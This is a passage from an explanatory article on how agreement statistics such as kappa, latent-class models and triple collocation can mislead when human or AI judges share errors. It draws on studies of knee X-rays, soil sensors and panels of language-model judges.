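| First set | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 90% | 0.80 |
| Second set | 85 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 0.44 |

In the first set, each rater passes half the answers, so Pₑ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. In the second, each passes 90%, so Pₑ is 0.82 and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44. Statisticians call this difference the prevalence effect, because kappa depends on how common each label is.

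The lower figure reflects a real weakness, although some call it a paradox. B also rejects 45 of the 50 answers that A rejects in the first set, but only 5 of the 10 that A rejects in the second. That is a problem for an evaluator looking for the rare bad answers, even though the raters agree on 90% of the second set.

In a real case from *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026), two vets examined the left eyes of 60 dogs to decide which dogs were fit to breed. They agreed on 53 dogs (88%), but kappa was only 0.18 because 52 of those agreements were approvals. When the researchers rearranged the data so that the vets agreed on 27 approvals and 26 refusals, kappa rose to 0.77. The paper recommends also reporting agreement for each label separately, which in the real data was 94% for approvals and 22% for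 refusals.

Kappa can be negative even when agreement is high, as *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* illustrates. If two raters pass the same 90 answers out of 100 and each rejects a different five of the remaining ten, they agree on 90% of the answers, but kappa is −0.05.

Other measures define chance differently. Gwet's AC1, which is designed to be steadier when one label dominates, gives 0.80 for the first set above and 0.88 for the second, so it rises where kappa falls. In one language of the benchmark described in *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), all three annotators chose the same label, out of two, for 84% of the items. Fleiss' kappa was 0.25 and AC1 was 0.88. A reader could conclude that the labels were nearly worthless from kappa alone, or nearly perfect from AC1 alone.

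The prevalence effect also makes it risky to require a fixed kappa. Take two raters with the same sensitivity and specificity whose mistakes are independent of each other. Their kappa is then

κ = J² · θ(1 − θ) / [p(1 − p)],

where J is Youden's J, θ is the true rate and p is the share they pass. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, kappa is 0.64 when half the answers are correct and 0.39 when nine in ten are. The raters are equally good in both cases. Yet they would pass the threshold of 0.60 that *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) describes as one industry standard in the first case and fail it in the second. The same paper notes that many texts ask for 0.80. Kowalska and colleagues call such cut-offs "somewhat arbitrary".

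Comparing raw agreement with kappa can mislead too. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 AI judges and warned that raw agreement overstates how well they discriminate. On MT-Bench, where people chose the better of two chatbot answers or called a tie, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human choice 85% of the time but had a kappa of 0.51. Correcting for chance cannot explain the whole gap, since 85% agreement on two equally common labels gives a kappa of 0.70. The percentage excludes items that people called ties, but the kappa apparently includes them, so the two figures probably cover different items.

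### Raters who make the same mistakes

None of these measures compares the raters' grades with the correct grades. If two raters give identical grades to 100 answers and 20 of those grades are wrong, kappa is 1 but each rater's accuracy is only 80%.

Suppose two other raters are also 80% accurate, but their mistakes are independent. If half the answers are correct, they agree on about 68% of them and their kappa is 0.36. A manager who chose between the pairs by kappa would keep the first pair, although raters like the second pair are much more useful. A majority vote of five raters with independent mistakes would be right about 94% of the time, compared with 80% for five raters who all made the same mistakes.

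In the running example, the judge's kappa is 0.62 with the truth but 0.69 with the labeller who missed the same 40 slips.

Raters can make the same mistakes for ordinary reasons. James mentions guidelines that oversimplify the task, deadlines that push people towards superficial judgements, and experts with similar training. Each can raise agreement while making the labels worse, as Aroyo and Welty found with long guidelines.

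### How much bias a high agreement rate allows

Measuring agreement with the truth itself would solve this problem, but it would not determine the size or direction of the bias. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a judge whose verdicts match the truth at rate r can have a bias as large as 1 − r in either direction.

The judge in the running example has a bias of only six points because its 120 wrong passes and 60 wrong rejections partly cancel out. Its estimate would be 78% instead of the true 60% if all 180 mistakes were wrong answers that it passed, and 42% if they were all correct answers that it rejected. In all three cases, it agrees with the truth on 82% of answers.

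This matters most when an evaluator compares systems. With 85% agreement, each system's score could be 15 points too high or too low, so only systems more than 30 points apart are certain to be ranked correctly. Suppose one system has a true rate of 70% and another has 50%. If the judge rejects correct answers from the first system on 15% of questions and passes wrong answers from the second on 15%, the measured rates are 55% and 65%, which reverses the ranking. Dorner and colleagues point out that leading systems often differ by only a few points. To guarantee the right order for such systems from agreement alone, an evaluator would need more than 99% agreement on each.

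This is a worst case. A judge cannot inflate a score by 15 points unless at least 15% of the answers are wrong, so a system with a true rate of 95% can gain at most five points. If the judge had the same sensitivity and specificity for every system, it would also rank them in the right order, but in practice its error rates vary between systems. When Dorner and colleagues ranked ten leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, using Llama-3 70B's answers as labels, the order changed substantially, even though 79% of those answers were correct. Reporting the two error rates for each system is therefore far more informative than reporting a single agreement figure.

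### Fifty knees and two reference standards

In medicine, the choice of reference standard can determine whether a finding appears at all. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 Hungarian high-school students with no medical training to decide which of 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis. Each student judged all 50 images twice, 28 days apart, once alone and once with help from an AI classifier. The order of the sessions was random. In the assisted session, students gave their own answer, saw the classifier's verdict and a map of the image areas it was based on, and then gave a final answer. The researchers had picked images on which the classifier matched the public labels only 70% of the time, so that students would sometimes have reason to overrule it.

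The public labels grade knees from 0 (healthy) to 4 (severe). The researchers left out grade 1 (doubtful); half the images had grade 0 and half had grades 2 to 4. Help from the classifier raised the students' accuracy against these labels from 60.4% to 65.3%, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.002).

A radiologist and two trainee radiologists then graded the same images without seeing the public labels, the classifier's predictions or one another's grades. They met to discuss the cases they disagreed on, and finally assigned grade 1 to 23 of the 50 images. On the remaining 27, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, but the gain was not significant in the main analysis (p = 0.178).

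Dropping 23 images affected the result more than changing the labels on the remaining 27. When Baltay and colleagues scored those 27 images against the public labels, the gain was not significant either (p = 0.087). With the new labels, the estimated effect was only a little smaller than before, but there were fewer images to detect it with. Two secondary tests did find a significant gain (p = 0.037 and p = 0.046), so the new labels don't show that the benefit was false.

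A better test keeps all 50 images. When Baltay and colleagues counted the 23 doubtful knees as healthy, the benefit almost vanished, and when they counted them as diseased, it was small and not significant. Most of the original gain came from these images. According to the public labels, seeing the classifier's prediction corrected 116 of the students' answers on them and made 26 wrong. But each "correction" moved a student to a label that the panel did not think the image supported. The classifier had learned from the same public collection, so students who followed it moved towards that collection's way of labelling borderline cases.

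It is unclear whether the panel is a better standard. Its Fleiss' kappa before the meeting was 0.181 on the five grades and 0.381 on the choice between healthy and diseased. On the 27 retained images it was 0.517, but those exclude the cases the panel found hardest. The panel sometimes gave different final grades to images that had received the same set of grades from the three readers before the meeting.

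Baltay and colleagues also suggest that the labels may have changed because the two groups of experts drew the boundaries in different places. The panel gave higher grades on average than the public collection (1.43 against 1.22). It moved five knees from healthy to diseased and none the other way, but this does not establish that the public labels miss disease, because every healthy knee was next to the boundary, while ten of the diseased knees had grades 3 or 4, far from it. Baltay and colleagues therefore claim only that their conclusions were unstable across two expert standards. For example, extraverted students were significantly less accurate by the public labels and slightly, though not significantly, more accurate by the panel's.

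### Telling slips from real differences

The panel's low kappa could mean that its members were careless, that they used different boundaries, or that the images did not contain enough information. Each cause needs a different remedy, and a single round of ratings is not enough to tell them apart.

Asking raters to judge the same items again can help. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Rieser and Hovy (2023) propose comparing the agreement between raters to each rater's consistency with their own earlier answers. Researchers in physiotherapy and speech pathology often report this consistency, but those who work on language rarely do.

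Suppose two raters grade the same 100 answers twice, a month apart. Each rater changes about 4 of their own grades, but the two disagree with each other on about 25 answers. A rater who changes 4 grades between rounds makes about 2 slips per round, and at that rate two raters with identical views would disagree on about 4 answers. The other 21 or so disagreements must have a more stable cause. If each rater had instead changed 25 grades, slips alone could explain all the disagreement between them.

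Tweets that people labelled positive, negative or neutral look more like the first case. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) covers 13 languages and four other datasets. Raters agreed with themselves more than with each other in every dataset except one, and the researchers attributed that exception to poor-quality Spanish labels. So the disagreement between raters probably came partly from understanding the task or the tweets differently, not just from carelessness.

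When asked to rate an item again, a rater who finds both labels reasonable may choose differently, which looks like carelessness unless raters can mark every label they would accept. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) models a rating in three parts: the labels a careful rater would accept, the slips that change them, and the way the rater picks one when forced to. In simulations with raters who slipped 30% of the time, slips had less effect than forced choices on which LLM judge came out best. Slips affected only the human labels, which were the same for every judge, whereas each judge had its own way of picking a single label. But slips did distort the estimate of how common a property was, so an evaluator who wants the true rate cannot ignore them.

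The other weakness is that a biased rater can be perfectly consistent. Norman and colleagues had judges compare pairs of answers several times and in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose the first answer half the time. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored above 0.95 for agreement with their own earlier verdicts, yet they chose the first answer at rates 19 and 12.5 percentage points away from 50%. Repeating the comparisons without swapping the answers would have missed this bias and made both judges look excellent.

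Repeat ratings also need blinding. A rater who can see the earlier label, or remembers it, may copy it, and one who sees a classifier's output may be influenced by it. The knee panel's organisers hid earlier labels and classifier outputs during the first reading. They also mixed in ten extra images chosen to include doubtful knees, so that readers would not assume every knee was clearly healthy or clearly diseased.

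### What adjudication can settle

Evaluators often ask a senior expert, or a meeting of the raters, to resolve disagreements. This works well for slips. If a rater passed a calculation because they overlooked a misplaced decimal point, a colleague can point it out, and the rater will usually accept the correction. Adjudicators can test an explanation by asking for the evidence behind each label.

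When the evidence supports both labels, a meeting can still produce a single answer, but that answer may depend on who argued better or who was more senior. The knee panel could record doubt by assigning grade 1, yet it still gave different grades to images with the same initial ratings. An evaluator can check for this by sending some cases to a second panel that hasn't seen the first panel's answers. If the panels often disagree after careful discussion, the evaluator should report those cases as indeterminate.

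Adjudicators who look only at disagreements also miss every mistake that the raters share. In the running example, the judge and the labeller disagree about 140 of the 1,000 answers, and the labeller is right about all 140. An expert who reviewed only those would conclude that the labeller never makes mistakes. The 40 shared mistakes are among the 860 answers on which the two agree. A random sample of 100 of those would contain four or five mistakes on average, and the expert would still have to notice them.

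### Whether human agreement is a ceiling

Many researchers have assumed that a machine's performance cannot exceed the level of agreement between human raters. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* was that agreement between raters approximates an upper limit on a classifier's performance. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, describe how this assumption led researchers to decide that WordSim-353 was no longer useful for improving language software, because programs had reached the level of its raters' agreement. Those researchers collected a new dataset, SimLex-999, partly for that reason.

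A single case shows why the assumption fails. Suppose each rater has a 70% chance of calling a particular comment toxic. Two raters will then agree 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A machine that always outputs "toxic" will agree with each rater 70% of the time, because only the rater's answer varies.

Richie and colleagues simulated this with two noisy raters and a simple model that learned from 1,000 of their labels. The model agreed with the raters more (average kappa about 0.35) than they agreed with each other (0.16), because training on many labels averaged out the noise. The model also did better in many simulations where the raters had different standards, but it did worse when they relied strongly on information it lacked. Higher agreement between raters still predicted a better model, which may be why people took agreement for a limit.

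Real tests give similar results. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 people rated 140 speech samples from language learners. An individual trained rater's scores correlated with the mean of all 80 at about 0.6 on average, but the mean was so stable that a machine could in principle reach 0.99. The mean could still be biased, so 0.99 is a limit on predicting the average rating, which may not match how well the learners speak.

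Such comparisons can also be unfair to people if the AI judge is compared with a majority label and people are compared with each other, because a majority label is less noisy than one person's. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people graded 168 images, and an AI judge's kappa with their majority label was 0.729, higher than the kappa between any two of them. Against each person individually, the judge's kappa was 0.53 to 0.58, while pairs of people averaged 0.53. The judge therefore agreed with individuals about as well as they agreed with each other, or slightly better.

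Agreement between raters does limit how accurate they can be. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) assumes that one rater being right never makes another less likely to be right. If two raters are each right on a fraction a of cases, then both are right on at least a² of the cases, and they agree on all of those. Their accuracy is therefore at most the square root of their agreement rate. For example, raters who agree on 64% of cases can be at most 80% accurate.

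Xu and colleagues combine this with a lower limit on the machine's accuracy. If the machine matches the raters' majority label on 85% of cases, they infer that it is at least 85% accurate, and so more accurate than the average rater. This inference requires that, when the majority is wrong, the machine gives the right label more often than it repeats the majority's mistake. The judge in the running example breaks that condition by repeating all of the labeller's mistakes, so its 86% match with the labels overstates its accuracy of 82%. The method can therefore make a machine look better than people when it has only learned their errors.

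Accuracy does have a ceiling when the goal is to predict which label a particular person will give. If 70% of people call a comment toxic and nothing is known about the rater, no single guess can match a randomly chosen rater more than 70% of the time. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) describes how to estimate this ceiling for emotion labels. The researchers divide each item's raters into two groups, use one to estimate the ceiling and score the classifier against the other. They treat a score clearly above the ceiling as a warning that the estimate was too low, that test labels had leaked into the training data, or that the ceiling and the score were not calculated the same way.

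## Whether agreement among biased instruments can reveal their errors

Two raters' agreement rate limits how accurate they can be, but it can't show which of them is more accurate. With three raters, an evaluator can sometimes work out the accuracy of each without any trusted labels. This requires conditional independence, meaning that among answers with the same true label, one rater's mistake doesn't make another rater's mistake more or less likely.

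Suppose three judges grade the same 1,000 answers, and each is as likely to misjudge a correct answer as a wrong one. Judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the answers, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if judges 1 and 2 have accuracies a₁ and a₂, their agreement rate is

A₁₂ = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).

Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 makes this easier to solve. For a judge of this kind, 2a − 1 is Youden's J, and the equation becomes

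2A₁₂ − 1 = J₁J₂.

The three agreement rates therefore give J₁J₂ = 0.48, J₁J₃ = 0.32 and J₂J₃ = 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only judge 1:

J₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

So J₁ is 0.8, which gives 0.6 for J₂ and 0.4 for J₃. Judges 1, 2 and 3 are therefore 90%, 80% and 70% accurate.

However, −0.8 is also a square root of 0.64. Judges who were right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree with one another exactly as often. If the true rate is 60%, this mirror solution puts it at 40%, and each judge's pass rate is the same under both. *Error Correcting Algorithms for Sparsely Correlated Regressors* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Zahrebelski and Pantridge, 2019) describes the same ambiguity for classifiers and resolves it by preferring the solution in which most of them are right more than half the time. That is usually safe, but it can fail on questions where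 most judges share a misconception.

### Estimating labels and error rates together

Real judges usually make one kind of mistake more often than the other. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method that allows for this. Dawid and Skene had patient records in mind, and one of their examples used five anaesthetists' ratings of the same patients' fitness for surgery.

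The documentation of Stan, a statistical programming language, sets out what their model leaves unknown: the true category of each item, how common each category is, and how likely each rater is to give each label to an item of each category. If an evaluator knew the true categories, working out the error rates would be simple counting. If the evaluator knew the error rates, the likely categories would follow from the ratings. Dawid and Skene start with a guess and alternate between the two:

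1. Guess which answers are correct, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and count how often each judge errs and how many answers are correct.
3. Use those rates to calculate the probability that each answer is correct.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with these probabilities in place of the guesses, until the figures stop changing.

Suppose the current estimates are that 60% of answers are correct and that judges 1, 2 and 3 are 90%, 80% and 70% accurate. Judge 1 passes an answer that judges 2 and 3 reject. The probability that an answer is correct and gets these verdicts is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.0324, and the probability that it is wrong and gets them is 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.0224. The answer therefore has a 59% chance of being correct (0.0324 / 0.0548), although two of the three judges rejected it. In the next round it counts as 0.59 of a correct answer and 0.41 of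 a wrong one.

Dawid and Skene called this a "slow but sure" way to find the values that make the observed ratings most probable. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, fitted the same kind of model to chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three experienced readers looked for thickening in the lining of the lungs. All three saw it in 34 men, and none saw it in 1,513. The model estimated that 5.4% of the men had thickening and that readers 1, 2 and 3 missed 23.5%, 35.6% and 25.1% of the cases. Treating the majority verdict as the truth lowers these miss rates to 14.5%, 25.0% and 15.8%, because a case that two readers miss then counts as healthy.

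Reader 2 seems to be the least accurate, but Walter and Irwig add that reader 2 may have used different criteria, and that the results are also consistent with readers 1 and 3 making the same mistakes.

### Counting unknowns

The X-ray data could not distinguish these explanations because estimating the model's unknowns took all the information in the data. For a single group of cases and three raters, there are seven unknowns, namely the true rate plus a sensitivity and a specificity for each rater. Three raters can give eight patterns of verdicts, but the total number of cases fixes the last count once the other seven are known, so the data supply only seven independent numbers.

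| Raters | Unknowns | Independent counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |
| 5 | 11 | 31 |

Three is therefore the smallest number of raters for which the true rate and the error rates can all be identified, meaning that unlimited data would determine a single value for each once the mirror solution is ruled out.

In 1980 the statisticians Hui and Walter showed that two raters are enough if they examine two groups with different true rates. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, explain why by counting. Each group supplies three independent counts, which makes six. There are also six unknowns: a true rate for each group, and a sensitivity and a specificity for each of the two tests. *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland*, a study of a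 tapeworm, gives Hui and Walter's general rule. With R tests, the number of groups S has to satisfy

S ≥ R / (2^(R−1) − 1),

which comes to two groups for two tests and one group for three.

To use this method for AI, a company could have two judges grade the answers of a strong system and a weak one. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the three assumptions the method requires. The systems must have different true rates of correct answers, and Lewis and Torgerson warn that the method can perform very poorly when the rates are close. Each judge must have the same error rates for both systems, which is doubtful if the strong system's mistakes are harder to spot. The judges' mistakes must also be independent of each other.

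Veterinary researchers take the assumption of independent errors seriously because two tests may rely on the same biology. Lewis and Torgerson find independence plausible for tests as different as examining organs by eye and detecting a parasite's DNA. For more similar tests, a researcher can add a term for the correlation between their errors, but each added term is another unknown, and estimating it requires more tests or more groups.

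Having at least as many counts as unknowns is necessary but not sufficient for finding the true rates. Suppose the company adds one term for the judges' shared mistakes on correct answers and another for those on wrong answers, then adds a third system to supply more counts. It now has nine unknowns and nine counts, but it still cannot find the true rates. Each system's results mix the verdicts that correct answers get with the verdicts that wrong answers get. A third mixture does not reveal what either set of verdicts looks like on its own, just as three greys mixed from the same two paints do not show exactly how dark the darker paint was.

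### Three sensors and no reference

Sensors that report numbers almost never agree exactly, so Earth scientists measure how closely their readings rise and fall together. Their method, triple collocation, compares three sources of data for the same places and times. Vural, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Assimilation of the SCATSAR-SWI with SURFEX*, used it for soil moisture in Austria. They compared satellite radar, which sends out a signal and measures the echo; a passive satellite sensor, which picks up natural microwave radiation; and a computer model of the soil.

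The method assumes that each reading x is related to the true value t by

x = α + βt + ε,

where α is a constant offset, β is a scale factor and ε is random error. If the random errors are unrelated to one another and to the truth, two instruments' readings vary together only because both follow t. Their covariance is then the product of their scale factors and the variance of t. With three instruments x, y and z, this gives the variance of x's random error:

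Var(εₓ) = Var(x) − Cov(x,y) · Cov(x,z) / Cov(y,z).

The fraction works like the calculation for the three judges. Multiplying the two covariances that involve x and dividing by the third gives the part of x's variance that comes from the truth, and the rest is error. For example, if x has a variance of 5, the two covariances that involve x are 4 and 2, and the third is 2, then the error variance is 5 − 4 × 2 / 2 = 1.

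Triple collocation measures how noisy an instrument is, but not the kind of systematic bias that matters for a reference standard. It can't give the offset, because every variance and covariance would stay the same if all three instruments read two units too high. It gives the scale factors only as ratios. In the example, z responds half as strongly as x to a change in the truth, but x might respond too strongly or too weakly. Users therefore choose one instrument and express the others' offsets and scales relative to it. Vural and colleagues adjusted their radar readings to match the distribution of values from the soil model, so if the model is too wet, the adjusted readings will be too.

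Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues reach the same limit using the differences between instruments, where a shared offset cancels out. They think a shared offset is easy to fix, like turning the zeroing screw on a scale. But zeroing a scale relies on knowing the weight of an empty pan, and someone grading essays has no equivalent known value. If two of three sensors have the same offset and the third has none, an evaluator who follows their rule of preferring the explanation with the fewest faulty sensors will wrongly blame the third.

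Triple collocation also has no data to spare, because it has exactly as many equations as unknowns. Its users must therefore know the correlation between errors in advance or have good reason to think it is small (Danielson, Johannessen and colleagues, 2018, *Exploitation of error correlation in a large analysis validation*). Vural and colleagues say researchers commonly assume that their combination of radar, passive sensor and model is independent. But Danielson and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which Yilmaz and Crow used ground measurements of soil moisture as a stand-in for the truth and found significant shared errors between a radar satellite and a passive one.

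In earlier work on wave heights and wind speeds, two satellite altimeters appeared to have small errors when researchers put both in the same trio of instruments, and larger errors when each was in a trio with a buoy instead. Allowing for the greatest error the altimeters might share at least doubled their estimated error variance.

### Two judges who are really one

The same thing happens with judges. Suppose that judges 1 and 2 are a single model under two names, with an accuracy of 80%, and that judge 3 is 70% accurate and makes independent mistakes. Judges 1 and 2 agree on everything, and each agrees with judge 3 on 62% of the answers (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). The earlier calculation now gives

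J₁² = 1 × 0.24 / 0.24 = 1.

The evaluator concludes that judges 1 and 2 are 100% accurate and that judge 3 is 62% accurate. These figures reproduce all three agreement rates exactly, so the evaluator can't detect the error from those rates. The only independent judge gets a score below its true accuracy.

A partial overlap in mistakes distorts the results in the same direction. Two judges that are each 80% accurate agree on 68% of answers if their mistakes are independent. If they share enough mistakes to agree on 80%, their calculated accuracy is 89% and judge 3's is 65%.

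Adding a fourth judge can reveal the duplicate. If all the mistakes are independent, J₁J₂ × J₃J₄ must equal J₁J₃ × J₂J₄, since both are the product of the same four numbers. If judge 4 is another independent judge with 70% accuracy, the left side is 1 × 0.16 = 0.16, but the right side is 0.24 × 0.24, or about 0.06. Walter and Irwig recommend a more general version of this check, which uses the six spare counts that four raters provide.

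But such checks detect only mistakes that some judges share more than others. If every judge passes the 40 plausible slips in the running example as often as it passes correct answers, and the judges' other mistakes are independent, their verdicts will look exactly as they would if 640 answers were correct. Dawid and Skene's algorithm will estimate a true rate of 64%, the model will fit perfectly, and adding more judges with the same weakness will only make the evaluator more confident. The algorithm finds whatever category the judges are all responding to, which here is "correct or plausibly wrong".

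### Any true rate from 0% to 100%

Without assumptions about errors, agreement gives no information about the true rate at all. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove this in one line. Let u be any pattern of verdicts, such as "judges 1 and 2 pass, judge 3 rejects". Its overall frequency p(u) is a mixture of its frequency among correct answers, f₁(u), and its frequency among wrong ones, f₀(u):

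p(u) = θ·f₁(u) + (1 − θ)·f₀(u).

Suppose each pattern is equally common among correct and wrong answers, so that f₁ and f₀ both equal p. The right side becomes θ·p(u) + (1 − θ)·p(u), which equals p(u) for any θ. Every true rate from 0% to 100% therefore fits the data perfectly. This holds for any number of judges and prompts, and for any amount of agreement between them.

In this scenario, the judges agree because they all respond to something unrelated to correctness, such as length. Chen and colleagues show that the true rate of correct answers could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, even assuming that judges pass correct answers at least as often as wrong ones, because the two pass rates could be equal. Requiring a small difference between them hardly helps. A judge that passes 75% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones gives a raw pass rate of 66% when only 10% of answers are correct.

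They also prove that more data would not help. A 95% confidence interval that is valid for every possible pattern of errors must run from 0% to 100% in at least 90% of samples, regardless of sample size.

Minimum levels of accuracy do narrow the range. Suppose the evaluator knows only that the judge in the running example passes at least 90% of correct answers and rejects at least 70% of wrong ones. If it passed no wrong answers at all, the whole 66% would come from correct answers, and since at least 90% of those pass, θ can be at most 0.66 / 0.9, or 73%. At the other extreme, the judge passes every correct answer and 30% of the wrong ones, so 0.66 = θ + 0.3(1 − θ), and θ is 51%. In general, with minimum sensitivity a and minimum specificity b,

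(p + b − 1) / b ≤ θ ≤ p / a,

cut off at 0 and 1 where necessary. The true 60% lies within the range of 51% to 73%. Chen and colleagues prove that nobody can narrow this range without further information, and it needs no assumption about whether judges err independently.

A panel's unanimous verdicts can serve the same purpose. If all its judges pass 50% of the answers, and at least 90% of those are correct, then θ is at least 45%. If they all reject another 20%, and at least 90% of those are wrong, θ is at most 82%. Recording which judges passed an answer, instead of just counting votes, also helps. When Chen and colleagues did this with three models that labelled toxic text, the range narrowed by about half. But the 90% minimums have to be established first, which normally takes trusted labels.

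### How far language models share errors

How much this matters in practice depends on how often judges make the same mistakes. Chen and colleagues expect language models to share mistakes because developers train them on much of the same text and synthetic data, and sometimes on one another's outputs.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using answers from more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This is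 a bad sign for label-free methods, because replacing weak judges with strong ones reduces the number of mistakes but makes the remaining ones more alike.

Later studies found the same pattern in more specialised tasks. When several of the 15 models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 mistakes that one automated judge had made when grading answers about health. Three language models repeated the mistake in 55.8% of their verdicts, about twice the 27.5% expected if the errors were independent.

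Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted such overlaps into a number of independent votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Kohli had nine models from seven companies judge whether one sentence follows from another, using 1,000 items from ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 human labels per item. The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the figure above 2.6. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the nine judges' figure to 1.9.

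The nine judges' majority vote was right 72% of the time, barely better than the best single judge. If the judges had erred independently, it would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong on 9.1% of the items, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Dawid and Skene's algorithm did slightly worse than a simple majority, at 70.7%, as one would expect if it gave judges extra weight for sharing common mistakes.

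Kohli treated the majority of the 100 human labels as the truth, but people often disagree about these items, so some of the judges' "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the nine judges were still worth only about 2.7 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people gave the same label.

The usual advice is to choose judges from different companies, but in Kohli's panel the three most similar pairs were all from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why such pairings may help so little. If two judges accept false claims at rates e₁ and e₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

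e₁e₂ + ρ·√(e₁(1 − e₁)·e₂(1 − e₂)).

The product e₁e₂ is how often the judges would err together by chance, and it remains however different they are. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, partly by training small classifiers (probes) to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of probe, choosing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

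The formula also shows that a second judge can be useless for checking the first even when their errors are far from perfectly correlated. In the running example, the labeller wrongly passes 10% of the 400 wrong answers and the judge passes 30%. If their mistakes were independent, 3% of the wrong answers would pass both. Because the judge repeats every one of the labeller's mistakes, 10% pass both, yet the correlation between their errors is only about 0.51.

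### Fourteen lenient judges

Judges can also all be too lenient. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues examined this in *Beyond Consensus* (not the survey of human label variation with the same main title). They had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had all 14 judge it. People spent about 200 hours checking the feedback from five of the models, and labels for a sixth already existed.

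Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy still looked high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strictest judge, caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest share of any judge.

A judge with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25% has a Youden's J of 0.21. It would give a score of 94% to a system whose feedback is valid 90% of the time and 86% to one whose feedback is valid half the time, shrinking a gap of 40 points to about 8.

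Voting made little difference. A majority vote of the 14 judges caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. If an evaluator started Dawid and Skene's algorithm from that vote, it would initially label about four-fifths of the invalid feedback as valid and count every judge that had correctly rejected it as wrong. Jain and colleagues did better by rejecting any feedback that at least four judges rejected. This caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still passed 95.5% of the valid feedback, but they needed human labels to choose the threshold of four.

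### What newer methods add and assume

Some recent methods do not assume that one judge's repeated verdicts are independent. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) asked each of seven models ten times per item whether an answer matched a reference answer, collecting 52,500 verdicts. On the subset with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the ten verdicts contained as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. They then fitted a model of the Dawid–Skene type, which treats the ten verdicts as independent. Across 42 settings, its 95% intervals for the rate at which a judge accepts wrong answers never contained the rate calculated from human labels, and it always underestimated the judges' total error rate.

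Zhang and Martinez instead give each item its own chance of a pass. These chances vary around one average for correct answers and another for wrong ones, and a single extra parameter describes how much they vary. On the balanced data, the new 95% intervals for the true rate and for wrongly accepted answers contained the right value 90% of the time, a large improvement. The method needs no labels, but it requires a judge with a Youden's J above zero and, in general, at least five verdicts per item instead of three.

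The method also depends on the assumed shape of the variation. When a judge passes an answer ten times out of ten, the evaluator cannot tell from the verdicts alone whether the answer is correct or a well-written mistake, so the evaluator uses the fitted curve to estimate how common such mistakes are. If the judge gave the same verdict every time on every item, ten verdicts would provide no more information than one, and Zhang and Martinez prove that no number of repetitions would then identify the true rate.

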